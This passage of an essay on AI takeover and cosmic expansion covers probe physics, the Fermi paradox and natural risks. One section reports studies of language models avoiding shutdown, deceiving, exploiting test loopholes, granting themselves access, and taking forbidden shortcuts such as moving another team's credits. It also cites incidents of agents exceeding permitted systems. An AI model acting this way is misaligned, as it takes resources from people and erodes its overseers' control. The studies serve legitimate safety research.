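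*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats an AI that cares slightly about humans as willing to give up perhaps a billionth of its resources for them, however rich it becomes. One commenter objects that people don't treat weak preferences this way. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might like to preserve the Earth but always find something it would rather do with the resources.

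Both accounts allow for expansion. If each preference gets a fixed share of resources, a slight wish to leave the stars untouched might protect one star in a billion, and the agent could use the others. If preferences compete for every star, it might protect none. The agent would then refrain from expanding only if it wanted to leave each star untouched more than it wanted to use it, or if it treated leaving the stars untouched as a rule that no gain could override.

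### Values that hold one another in check

Francis Heylighen, a Brussels researcher who studies evolution and intelligence, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that living things have many separate values that respond to different situations. He rejects the idea that an intelligent agent's values add up to a single score. For example, a hungry person eats freely but remembers their diet when less hungry, and an animal approaching food may run away when it hears a twig crack. These values often conflict, which Heylighen considers useful because when one value favors an extreme plan, others usually weigh against it.

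He also draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that reaching a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, rather than making one number as large as possible. For example, a person whose body temperature is 37 degrees doesn't need more heat. An agent with only goals of this kind might need resources to stay within its limits, but it wouldn't want more of everything.

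Heylighen thinks that language models have absorbed the varied values in the texts people wrote, and that they get their goals from users' prompts. When asked how to tackle climate change, a model will typically list several approaches instead of pursuing one and ignoring everything else. He doubts that a single-minded maximiser could work at all. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and countless other things, and how its precautions interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but makes rust more likely. Even a computer that used every particle in the universe could not examine all the combinations.

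This last argument is the weakest, because an agent doesn't have to examine every possibility before it acts. A company can build a factory without listing everything that might go wrong, and a superintelligence could launch a probe after considering a few thousand risks. Yudkowsky and Soares might see Heylighen's endless list of obstacles as support for their view, since an agent that can never finish preparing always has a use for more resources.

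His argument about conflicting values is better, but human history limits what we can infer from it. People have the mixed and inconsistent values he describes, and they have settled every continent except Antarctica. Most people in any generation stayed where they were, but a few left, and nobody could stop them. In a single superintelligence, the values that favoured staying might have more control over the ones that favoured leaving. Even so, they would be more likely to prevent the agent from taking every star than from taking a few, because using up an entire universe is the kind of extreme plan that would probably conflict with some other value.

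### What training produces

We can't examine the goals of a superintelligence, but researchers can test whether training makes present-day models more inclined to pursue instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, examines whether reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results, has this effect on language models. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, contains 76 tasks in six groups: avoiding shutdown, hacking computers, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing well-behaved for strategic reasons, and deception. In one task, the model is in charge of a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and must say whether it would consider subtle ways of managing them. Another model judges the answer.

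Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these tasks to test 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from across its later training. After the model learned to imitate example answers, 25.0 percent of its replies contained instrumental reasoning. The figure rose to 38.2 percent after training on people's or models' preferences between answers. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The figure reached 46.1 percent early in this stage but fell to 11.8 percent by the end. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5 percent after the imitation stage to 22.4 percent at the end.

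In these models, more reinforcement learning did not steadily increase instrumental reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that checks only whether an answer is correct gives a model little reason to acquire resources. They also warn that the final model might still have such reasoning but be less likely to express it. The measurements are rough. With only 76 tasks, one different answer changes the result by 1.3 percentage points. Two judging models agreed on only 69 percent of the replies on average, and on 55 percent when measured instrumental reasoning was at its peak. The *p*-values for the overall decline differ between the paper's abstract and its results section, but all are below the usual 0.05 threshold.

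Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested actions instead of written answers by having seven models do maintenance work on an isolated Linux computer. Each run consisted of ten tasks, and some runs included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests. Judges looked for actions beyond what the work required. For example, a model asked to set up secure remote access would count as seeking power if it also gave itself a permanent key to the computer. After correcting for the judges' errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated that the models sought power in between 0 and about 5 percent of cases. Finding loopholes in the tests and resisting changes to the goal were more pronounced problems.

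A further experiment tested whether models overstep because doing so is useful. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. It could ask for more money or take credits from another team without permission. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one.

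Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that the models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the approved method was available, and in 37 when that method was blocked. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was allowed, they took it 7.6 percentage points more often if it was useful than if it was useless. This supports the idea that usefulness influences what models do, which is part of the instrumental convergence thesis.

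But the models seem to have sought resources to complete their assigned tasks. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after trying the approved steps, and it moved 500 credits from another team. A model seeking resources for their own sake, or for a larger plan, would have had reason to take more. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it, and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign that the models were carrying out coherent long-term plans against their users.

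In 2026, AI developers also reported incidents in which agents went beyond the systems or tasks they were permitted to work on. These incidents count against Heylighen's expectation that learned values will guide every step a language model takes. They show that an agent may break rules to finish a job even without a desire for power, but they don't show that its goal is unlimited. An agent trying to pass one test and an agent trying to control a galaxy could both break into the same computer, because neither has reached its goal yet.

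To tell these agents apart, we would have to watch what they did after they succeeded. An agent with a limited goal would have little reason to continue, while one with an unlimited goal would look for more computers. The SysAdmin experiment comes closest to this test because it measures what models take beyond what they need. However, each task allowed at most 25 exchanges with the computer. Training models on longer assignments might also produce different goals. A model trained on tasks with a clear end gets no reward for continuing past it, whereas a model trained to increase a company's profits can always earn more reward by increasing them further.

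## What expansion would cost and why none is visible

The case for expansion depends on its requiring few resources. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, concluded that a civilisation with one star could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within their range using about six hours of that star's light.

Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to look for designs that known physics allows and that people could plausibly build one day. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce deliberately anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform. Both assumptions should be at least as safe for a superintelligence as for people.

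### Taking Mercury apart

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and nearly all of it escapes into space. Armstrong and Sandberg would collect it with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors orbiting the Sun that concentrate its light on engines or solar cells. Mercury would supply the material. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to about 4 kilograms per square metre. That is the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, and a mirror could be far thinner.

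The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, a tenth of that energy goes into launching rock into space, and half of the rock is usable for collectors. They allow five years to turn the rock into collectors in the right orbit. At these rates, each square kilometre of panels can provide the material for nearly 700 more in five years, and each of those can do the same. About six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. Their own calculation puts the total time at 31 years, with most of Mercury disappearing in the last four.

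Growth is fast enough that the swarm would still be ready in two or three centuries if turning rock into collectors took fifty years instead of five. But this growth requires machines that can build more machines from Mercury's rock without supplies from Earth, and nobody has built one. NASA had a design for a self-copying factory on the Moon in 1980 but never tested it.

### Launching and stopping

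The part of the probe that copies itself has to be light, because everything else about the launch depends on its mass. A design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to make a copy. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams, including an AI and manipulator arms, and keep 500 tonnes as an upper limit. The acorn comparison is optimistic, since an acorn grows in soil that other organisms have prepared, while the probe would have to start on an asteroid.

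A launcher that stays at home, such as a coilgun (a long row of electromagnets) or a powerful laser, would save the probe from carrying fuel for the launch. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the launcher wastes half its energy, but they don't design one. A coilgun that accelerated probes at a million times the Earth's gravity would have to be about 1.4 million kilometres long to get them to half the speed of light. That is more than three times the distance to the Moon, so lasers or particle beams may be better.

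At the other end nobody is waiting to slow the probe down, so it has to carry its own brakes. The relativistic rocket equation gives the speed *v* that it can lose:

*v* = *c* tanh(*u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁))

Here *c* is the speed of light, *u* is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of *c*, *m*₀ is the mass before braking and *m*₁ is the mass that arrives. Nuclear fission gives a *u* of about 0.04, fusion about 0.08 and antimatter about 0.57. To stop 30 grams from half the speed of light, a fission rocket needs a mass of 31 tonnes before braking, about a million times the mass that arrives.

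Armstrong and Sandberg compare four ways of doing this. They assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest, to allow for losses.

| Braking method | Mass of probe | Launch speed | Galaxies in range | Total energy | Launch time, 30-gram payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of *c* | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes | 938 years |
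| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% of *c* | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% of *c* | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 1 kilogram | 99% of *c* | 4.1 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The energy column is for the 30-gram payload, and the launch times hold only if the whole swarm does nothing else. The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only on trips to very distant galaxies.

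After landing, each probe would build its own swarm and launch probes at the stars around it. Because each site launches probes directly at their final targets, two or three generations of copying are enough to reach nearly every star. This leaves little time for the probes' goals to change. It also weakens Hanson's argument that selection would favour colonists who hurry on and waste what they find, which depends on many generations of short trips.

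### The weak points

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable part of the design. Under the rocket equation, halving the speed of the fission exhaust would square the ratio of starting mass to final mass, raising the probe's starting mass from 31 tonnes to about 32 million tonnes.

The launch times also account for energy but not for the supply of fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium, which is plenty for the small fission probes. With 500-tonne payloads, the fission probes would together weigh about 10²⁰ kilograms, and most of that would be fuel. This is tens of thousands of times more uranium than Mercury has, so there would not be enough fuel for the launch that the table lists at 938 years. The antimatter row includes only the energy the fuel will contain, which assumes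 that factories waste none in making it. Even if they wasted 99 percent of their energy, the launch would take only about a day and a half, but physicists have so far made only billionths of a gram of antimatter.

Dust is dangerous because of the speed. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain weighing just over a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, which is the most that Armstrong and Sandberg expect a probe to survive. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is

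*R* = *e*^(*dAρ*)

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the area of the probe's front and *ρ* is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the furthest galaxies, this comes to about 31. If dust were ten times as dense, the exponent would be ten times as large, and each of those galaxies would take about 700 trillion probes. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that it would then be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. Their own formula is less pessimistic, since forty probes per galaxy would still be enough out to about 1.4 billion light-years.

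The formula is much more restrictive about the size of the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that its front is only one square centimetre in area. That is believable for a 5-kilogram probe, which could be a thin rod some tens of metres long, but a 35-tonne fission probe would have to be about 18 kilometres long, even if it were solid uranium. A wider probe would need a shield. Armstrong and Sandberg mention several possible kinds of shield but leave them out of the calculation.

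Later work has clarified the problem but not removed it. Thiem Hoang and colleagues calculated in 2017 that on a trip to the nearest star system at a fifth of the speed of light, dust could wear away about half a millimetre of a craft's surface, a loss that a shield could absorb. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, points out that near the speed of light, the launch energy, the force of dust impacts and the difficulty of braking all increase together. A cautious agent could avoid much of this by flying more slowly, but some galaxies would then be out of reach.

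### How far the probes could get

Under the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of space is accelerating, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can see.

By Ord's estimate, a craft that averages half the speed of light can get half as far as light, and so reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. To maintain that average, it would have to keep its engines running or stop along the way to launch again. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for the same speed is only 116 million, because they count only bright galaxies and assume that their probes coast the whole way. The expansion of space slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes, which roughly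 halves its range. Even a craft that maintained its average speed could reach only about 20 million galaxies at a tenth of the speed of light. Below about 0.2 percent of the speed of light, it couldn't escape from the Milky Way without some trick such as moving outwards from star to star.

An agent that wants its probes to report back can use only the galaxies within half the distance light can reach, about 2 billion of them. This limit matters to an agent that wants the answer to a single enormous calculation, but not to one that wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't care where they are.

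About three galaxies pass out of reach every year, which is one part in 5 billion of the total. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years loses about 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20 percent. An agent should therefore wait a year if that would make its probes faster or safer by one part in 5 billion. Even an agent determined to take everything has no reason of this kind to rush, and could spend thousands of years testing whether its probes copy themselves reliably. It would be confined to the local group, which has 55 galaxies, only after about 150 billion years.

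All these limits depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, staying constant. If it weakened quickly enough, there would be no limit on the number of galaxies a probe could eventually reach. If it grew stronger, it could tear apart galaxies and finally atoms, so waiting would be a mistake. Current measurements fit a constant value but don't rule out the alternatives.

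### What an empty sky is evidence for

If launching probes is this easy, others could have done it before us. Armstrong and Sandberg used their equations to calculate how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached the Milky Way by now. Probes that left 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from any of 2.6 million galaxies. For probes that left 5 billion years ago at 99 percent of the speed of light, the number is 388 million. Yet nobody seems to have arrived. The conflict between expecting many civilisations and seeing none is called the Fermi paradox.

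The paradox gives us a way to test predictions about superintelligence. If superintelligences were common and usually expanded, we should see the results, or we should not be here to look because one of them would have used the Earth for something else. Suppose that *N* civilisations have arisen near enough for us to see what became of them, and that each had a chance *q* of giving rise to a visible expansion. If the chances are independent, the probability of an empty sky is

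(1 − *q*)^*N*

With 1,000 civilisations and a *q* of 1 percent, the chance of an empty sky is about 1 in 23,000. For that chance to reach even 5 percent, *q* would have to be no more than about 0.3 percent. But if *N* is zero, the sky is certain to be empty whatever *q* is, so we learn nothing about *q* from looking at it.

The probability *q* is the product of the chances that a civilisation builds a superintelligence, that the superintelligence expands, and that the expansion is visible. If these chances are 10, 20 and 50 percent, *q* is 1 percent. We might therefore see no expansion because civilisations die before they build anything powerful, even if a superintelligence would want to expand.

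Armstrong and Sandberg think it would be hard to keep *q* close to zero by motives alone. Some members of a civilisation would want to spread, and others would want to escape their rulers. A government that wanted neither expansion nor escapes might still send "police probes" ahead of possible fugitives to stop them from settling anywhere. These arguments are about societies with factions, so they are weaker for a singleton that controls everyone at home.

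The assumption that each superintelligence chooses independently may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that intelligence itself leads every superintelligence to stay at home, and a 50 percent chance that it leads every one to expand. The chance of an empty sky is then 50 percent, whether there are ten civilisations or ten million. In that case, if others had existed, an empty sky would be strong evidence that a superintelligence built on Earth would also stay at home. But Armstrong and Sandberg find it hard to believe that minds with very different origins and goals would all reach the same conclusion.

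Two other proposals explain the silence without assuming that superintelligences prefer not to expand. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that civilisations can't keep growing exponentially, so only those that grow slowly last. This may well be true of societies that depend on one planet. But building a Dyson swarm takes only a few decades of exponential growth, and after that the speed of light would rule out exponential growth anyway. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that civilisations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could share the galaxy without detecting one another. On Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, 5,000 years would be more than enough to launch probes, which could keep spreading after their makers had died out.

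### Why there may be nobody to see

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we have no good reason to be surprised by an empty sky. Most estimates of the number of civilisations in the galaxy start from an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

The factors are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of Earth-like planets around each of those stars, the fraction of these planets on which life begins, the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence, the fraction of civilisations that become detectable, and how long they last. *N* here covers one galaxy at one time, so it isn't quite the same as the number of civilisations whose expansion we could have seen. People usually multiply their best guesses for each factor.

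An average can hide how little people know about how common life is. Suppose we think it equally likely that life begins on nearly every suitable planet or on only one in 10³⁰, and that the galaxy has ten billion suitable planets. The expected number of living planets is then about five billion, even though there is a 50 percent chance that the galaxy has essentially none besides our own.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore give each factor a range and draw a value from every range, many thousands of times. Astronomers know the rate of star formation to within about a factor of ten, but a civilisation's lifespan is uncertain by about seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the rate at which life begins by at least a hundred. Some steps from simple chemicals to a self-copying molecule might be easy, but others might depend on many parts coming together in the right order by chance.

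Sandberg summarises the results as a 53 percent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the visible universe. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but a minority of cases with very many civilisations raises that average, and the median is about one. To check whether their own pessimism had produced these results, the three also ran the calculation using only other researchers' published estimates, which probably lean towards optimism. The chance of being alone in the Milky Way was still about 30 percent.

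The calculation reflects how little we know, as Sandberg acknowledges when he calls it "armchair astrobiology". The probabilities could change completely if biologists learned how life begins. Until then, no one knows enough about the origin of life to be sure that the galaxy should be full of civilisations.

Finding no other civilisations still changes the probabilities, though mostly not the ones that matter for predicting a superintelligence. If we assume that an established civilisation would eventually settle its whole galaxy, finding none in ours raises the probability of fewer than one civilisation per galaxy from 52 to 99.6 percent. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord show that estimates change most for the factors we knew least about, such as the origin of life, and much less for how long civilisations last. This makes the Great Filter more likely to be behind us, which they consider good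 news, though they add that it doesn't make us safe.

The same reasoning applies to *q*. Suppose we think it equally likely that no civilisation ever leads to a visible expansion and that each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, and that *N* is equally likely to be zero or 1,000. When we find the sky empty, the probability that no civilisation ever leads to a visible expansion rises from 50 percent to 67 percent. If we had started out 90 percent sure that *N* was zero, it would rise only to 53 percent. To infer from the empty sky that superintelligences do not expand, we first have to show that there were superintelligences to observe.

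### Loud and quiet civilisations

Hanson has a different reason for thinking that expanding civilisations are real, based on when we appeared. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) suppose that life on Earth had to get through *n* "hard steps", each very unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing them all by time *t* then grows roughly as *tⁿ*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years has a million times the chance of one that lasts 5 billion. Small, dim stars can burn for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we would be strangely early, with more than 99 percent of advanced life still to come, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more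 than 50 billion years.

They explain this with a deadline. "Loud" civilisations, which they also call "grabby", expand fast, visibly change the regions they control and prevent anyone else from evolving there. They will fill the universe within a few billion years, so a civilisation like ours could only appear before then. "Quiet" civilisations don't expand or change much, and eventually die out.

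The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues take the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They set how often loud civilisations appear by assuming that our date is typical of when such civilisations begin. They infer from the empty sky that the third parameter, the speed of expansion, must be high. A civilisation that starts a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light is visible for a billion years before it arrives. At 99 percent of the speed of light, that falls to about 10 million years, so at any given time we probably wouldn't see one coming.

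According to these results, loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, each will eventually hold between a hundred thousand and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If this is right, a superintelligence from Earth could never have the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts, because neighbours would take almost all of them. Even 30 million galaxies is less than a fifth of a percent of that total.

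The model also limits how many quiet civilisations we should expect nearby. On their website, Grabby Aliens, Hanson and colleagues calculate that there would have to be over ten thousand quiet civilisations for every loud one before we could expect one ever to have existed in our galaxy. If quiet civilisations last a million years, the ratio would have to be over ten million before we could expect one to be active here now.

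The model is weak support for the claim that superintelligences expand, because it assumes that some civilisations do and uses them to explain why we are early. We may not be early if planets around small stars turn out to be bad places for advanced life, or if the hard steps were easier than the model assumes. The model also works if only one civilisation in a thousand becomes loud, so someone who accepts all of it could still think that a particular superintelligence would probably not expand.

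### Looking for waste heat

Some large structures should be visible from a great distance. A Dyson swarm can't destroy the energy it collects, so it has to release that energy as heat. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would be at roughly 630 kelvin and would glow mainly in the infrared. Astronomers can therefore look for stars or whole galaxies that give off too little visible light and too much infrared.

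The G-HAT survey looked for civilisations that use most of their galaxy's light. In 2015 it reported no sign, among about 100,000 galaxies, of one that turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimate that if half of all civilisations want to rebuild their galaxy and 1 percent of those succeed, this result raises the probability of less than one civilisation per galaxy from 52 to 66 percent. Searches of about a thousand nearby stars raise it by only one percentage point.

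Project Hephaistos looks for swarms around individual stars. In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues reported that they had searched about five million stars and found seven, all small and dim, with more infrared light than they could easily explain. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion soon found radio sources very close to three of them, which suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were producing the extra infrared. In 2025, sharper radio images of one of the three showed what looked like a giant black hole pulling in matter in a distant galaxy. The other four still lack a settled explanation, but dust or an unseen galaxy seems much more likely than a swarm.

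These surveys could easily miss an agent that used little starlight. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy, so an advanced civilisation might not bother to collect starlight. It might also use almost no energy for now, like the sleepers in the aestivation hypothesis. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than taking it openly, since a single swarm in each galaxy is enough to launch the probes and we would be unlikely to notice it. Ord describes how an expanding civilisation could delay visible work in each galaxy until the light could no longer warn anyone in its path. The searches are therefore much weaker evidence against expansion by an agent with a reason to hide than against open, large-scale expansion.

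### Can AI be the Great Filter?

An AI that kills its makers and then fills the galaxy with probes can't be the Great Filter, because its own expansion would be visible. An astronomer who saw the probes couldn't tell whether the makers were still alive. Some people have suggested that the sky is empty because AI destroys the civilisations that build it, but that could explain the empty sky only if the AI didn't then expand visibly itself.

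Garrett, an astronomer, argued in 2024 that superintelligence could nevertheless be the filter. He proposed that it usually arrives before a civilisation has secure settlements on more than one planet, and that technological civilisations therefore typically last less than 200 years. With lifespans that short, even optimistic versions of Drake's equation give few detectable civilisations at any one time.

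For this to work, AI has to end nearly every civilisation and leave nothing visible behind. The lifespan in Drake's equation is how long a civilisation's technology can be detected, so an AI that kept its factories running would extend it. Garrett's explanation therefore requires that the AI die with its makers, shut itself down, or stay small and inconspicuous. It could die with them if two armies destroyed everything with weapons controlled by less capable AI, but then the filter would be a war that happened before superintelligence existed. It could shut down or stay small if its goals were limited, and the filter would then depend on the goals of most superintelligences. In every case, there could be very few exceptions. If 1,000 civilisations near enough for us to see had built such machines and only 1 percent of the machines had expanded, the chance of an empty sky would again be about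 1 in 23,000.

To explain why no expansion is visible, a disaster would also have to strike quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation could finish launching its probes within a few decades of acquiring dangerous technologies. A disaster that usually happened within 200 years would therefore still let some civilisations, or their machines, escape.

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction therefore fits badly with a universe full of civilisations like ours. If many of them had built superintelligences that killed everyone and spread through space, some of those superintelligences should have reached us by now or left visible gaps in the sky. But this is no reason for reassurance, because the prediction also fits a universe where no other civilisation has arisen near enough for us to see. In that case, the first superintelligence within sight could be the one that people build.

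## Whether it would remove asteroid and pandemic risks

Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would nearly eliminate the natural risks to humanity, by preventing disasters or settling people on other worlds. He bases this on what it could do. A machine that can take Mercury apart can presumably deflect an asteroid, but whether it would depends on what it values and what it stands to lose.

### Whose risk it would reduce

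A superintelligence that valued people would have reason to stop both asteroids and pandemics, though it would probably find asteroids easier. It could divert an asteroid without anyone's help. To end pandemics, it would have to change how people live, by testing them for new infections, cleaning the air in their buildings and keeping them away from animals that carry dangerous viruses. Some people would refuse its vaccines, and if it respected that, it might prevent nearly all pandemic deaths without eliminating the risk of a pandemic.

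A superintelligence might also value only some people. If it served a single government, it could vaccinate that country's citizens and nobody else. But it couldn't protect only those citizens from a large asteroid, because the impact would ruin harvests everywhere, and deflecting the asteroid would protect every country.

An indifferent AI would have reason to develop a vaccine only while it needed people, and perhaps only for the workers who ran its power stations and made its computer chips. In the Noema interview *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom describes an AI that wants only paperclips and soon realises it would do better without humans, because they might switch it off. Once robots could do those workers' jobs, such an AI would have a reason to let a pandemic spread.

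The same AI would want to avoid an asteroid strike while its equipment was on Earth. But it could protect itself without protecting anyone else, by burying its computers or keeping copies on the Moon. It would have most reason to deflect the asteroid if it had a lot of equipment on the surface that was hard to move or replace. After it had spread to a thousand star systems, losing the Earth might reduce what it owned by only a thousandth. It might still deflect the asteroid, since that would take few of its resources, but only if it had a further use for the planet.

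Some natural hazards threaten machines more than people. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, points out that a moderate solar storm does almost no harm to living things but can disrupt power networks, pipelines and satellites. An AI indifferent to people would have its own reasons to protect the power grid against solar storms, and anyone still connected to the grid would benefit.

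| Hazard | Main danger to people | Danger to an indifferent AI on Earth | Danger once it has spread to other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Fires, then failed harvests | Wrecked equipment and less sunlight for solar panels | Loss of one site |
| Natural pandemic | Illness and death | A shortage of workers, while it needs them | None |
| Supervolcano | Failed harvests | Ash and less sunlight | Lower output at one site |
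| Severe solar storm | Long power cuts | Damaged power networks and satellites | Damage at one site |

An indifferent AI could also raise or lower the risk to people by accident. If it mined the asteroids that pass near the Earth, it would remove an impact hazard. But if it surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm that let no light through, the Earth would freeze, which would be worse than almost any asteroid impact.

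### How large the natural risks are

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 report on whether people should delay superintelligence, takes its figures from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about 1 in 1,000,000. He puts the total for all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from supervolcanoes. He lists natural pandemics separately, also at about 1 in 10,000, because human activity affects them so much.

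These figures are judgements, but there is a way to check the total without listing every hazard. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction is *μ* in every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is

*e*^(−*μt*)

If the chance of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have less than one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be one in ten. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago, the rate that leaves one chance in ten falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's estimate for natural causes is slightly below this.

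The method covers undiscovered hazards, since our ancestors would have faced those too. One objection is that people would find a record of survival however dangerous the past had been, because nobody is left to keep records after an extinction.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer this survivorship objection by modelling how long our ancestors needed to become capable of studying their own past. If this usually took a million years but species like ours usually died out after a thousand, the few that succeeded would typically have done so after about a thousand years. Our history is two hundred times as long, which is evidence against such a high extinction rate. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the limit of 1 in 14,000 by a factor of no more than about 1.2. Our survival would be no evidence about the risk only if becoming a scientific species always took a fixed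 time of nearly 200,000 years, and they think evolution and culture depend too much on chance for that.

Baum accepts that people have probably not survived 200,000 years by extraordinary luck, but he denies that we can learn much from this about modern civilisation. Astronomers estimate that the Earth gets a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, which disrupted telegraphs, somewhere between once a century and once every 500 years. Hunter-gatherers, who had no power grids, lived through hundreds of these storms without noticing any damage. Large eruptions may be similar. Baum cites an estimate that eruptions of at least a trillion tonnes happen about once every 17,000 years. Our ancestors survived several, but they did not depend on food from another continent.

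A natural event could also trigger a human-made disaster. If a small object from space exploded in the atmosphere during a period of international tension, a government could mistake the explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Baum counted seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which a small object from space hit the Earth's atmosphere or surface and caused some kind of military reaction.

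How much this adds to natural existential risk depends on how often people would recover from the collapse of civilisation. If they nearly always would, humanity's long record of survival is still evidence about most of that risk. If many collapses were permanent, natural risk could be much higher than Ord's estimates. Baum doesn't estimate how much higher and calls his conclusions tentative.

Baum divides risk into the hazard itself, the people exposed to it, and how badly it would harm them. Bostrom's examples, such as stopping an asteroid or moving some people out of its way, mostly concern the first two. If most of the danger comes from fragile food supplies and armies that might overreact, a superintelligence could remove much of it by storing grain and improving communication between governments, neither of which requires extraordinary intelligence.

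### Asteroid defence without superintelligence

People have already removed much of the uncertainty about large asteroids. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that astronomers have identified the paths of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide. They cite Ord's estimate that the chance of one that size hitting the Earth in the coming century is 1 in 120,000. Most such impacts would leave survivors. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, the leading proposed cause of the dinosaurs' extinction, was about ten kilometres wide, and some researchers think groups of people could survive even an impact of that size.

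Surveys can show that an asteroid will miss the Earth, but they don't change its path. In February 2025, astronomers briefly estimated a 3 percent chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, would hit the Earth in 2032. Within days, further observations had all but ruled out a collision.

People might be able to deflect an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. In September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moon about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid, and shortened the moon's orbit by about half an hour. A small push is enough if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it more than 3,000 kilometres in ten years. The push also changes how long the asteroid takes to go round the Sun, which can make the displacement about three times as large, or more than the Earth's radius. The same push a month before impact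 would move it less than a hundred kilometres.

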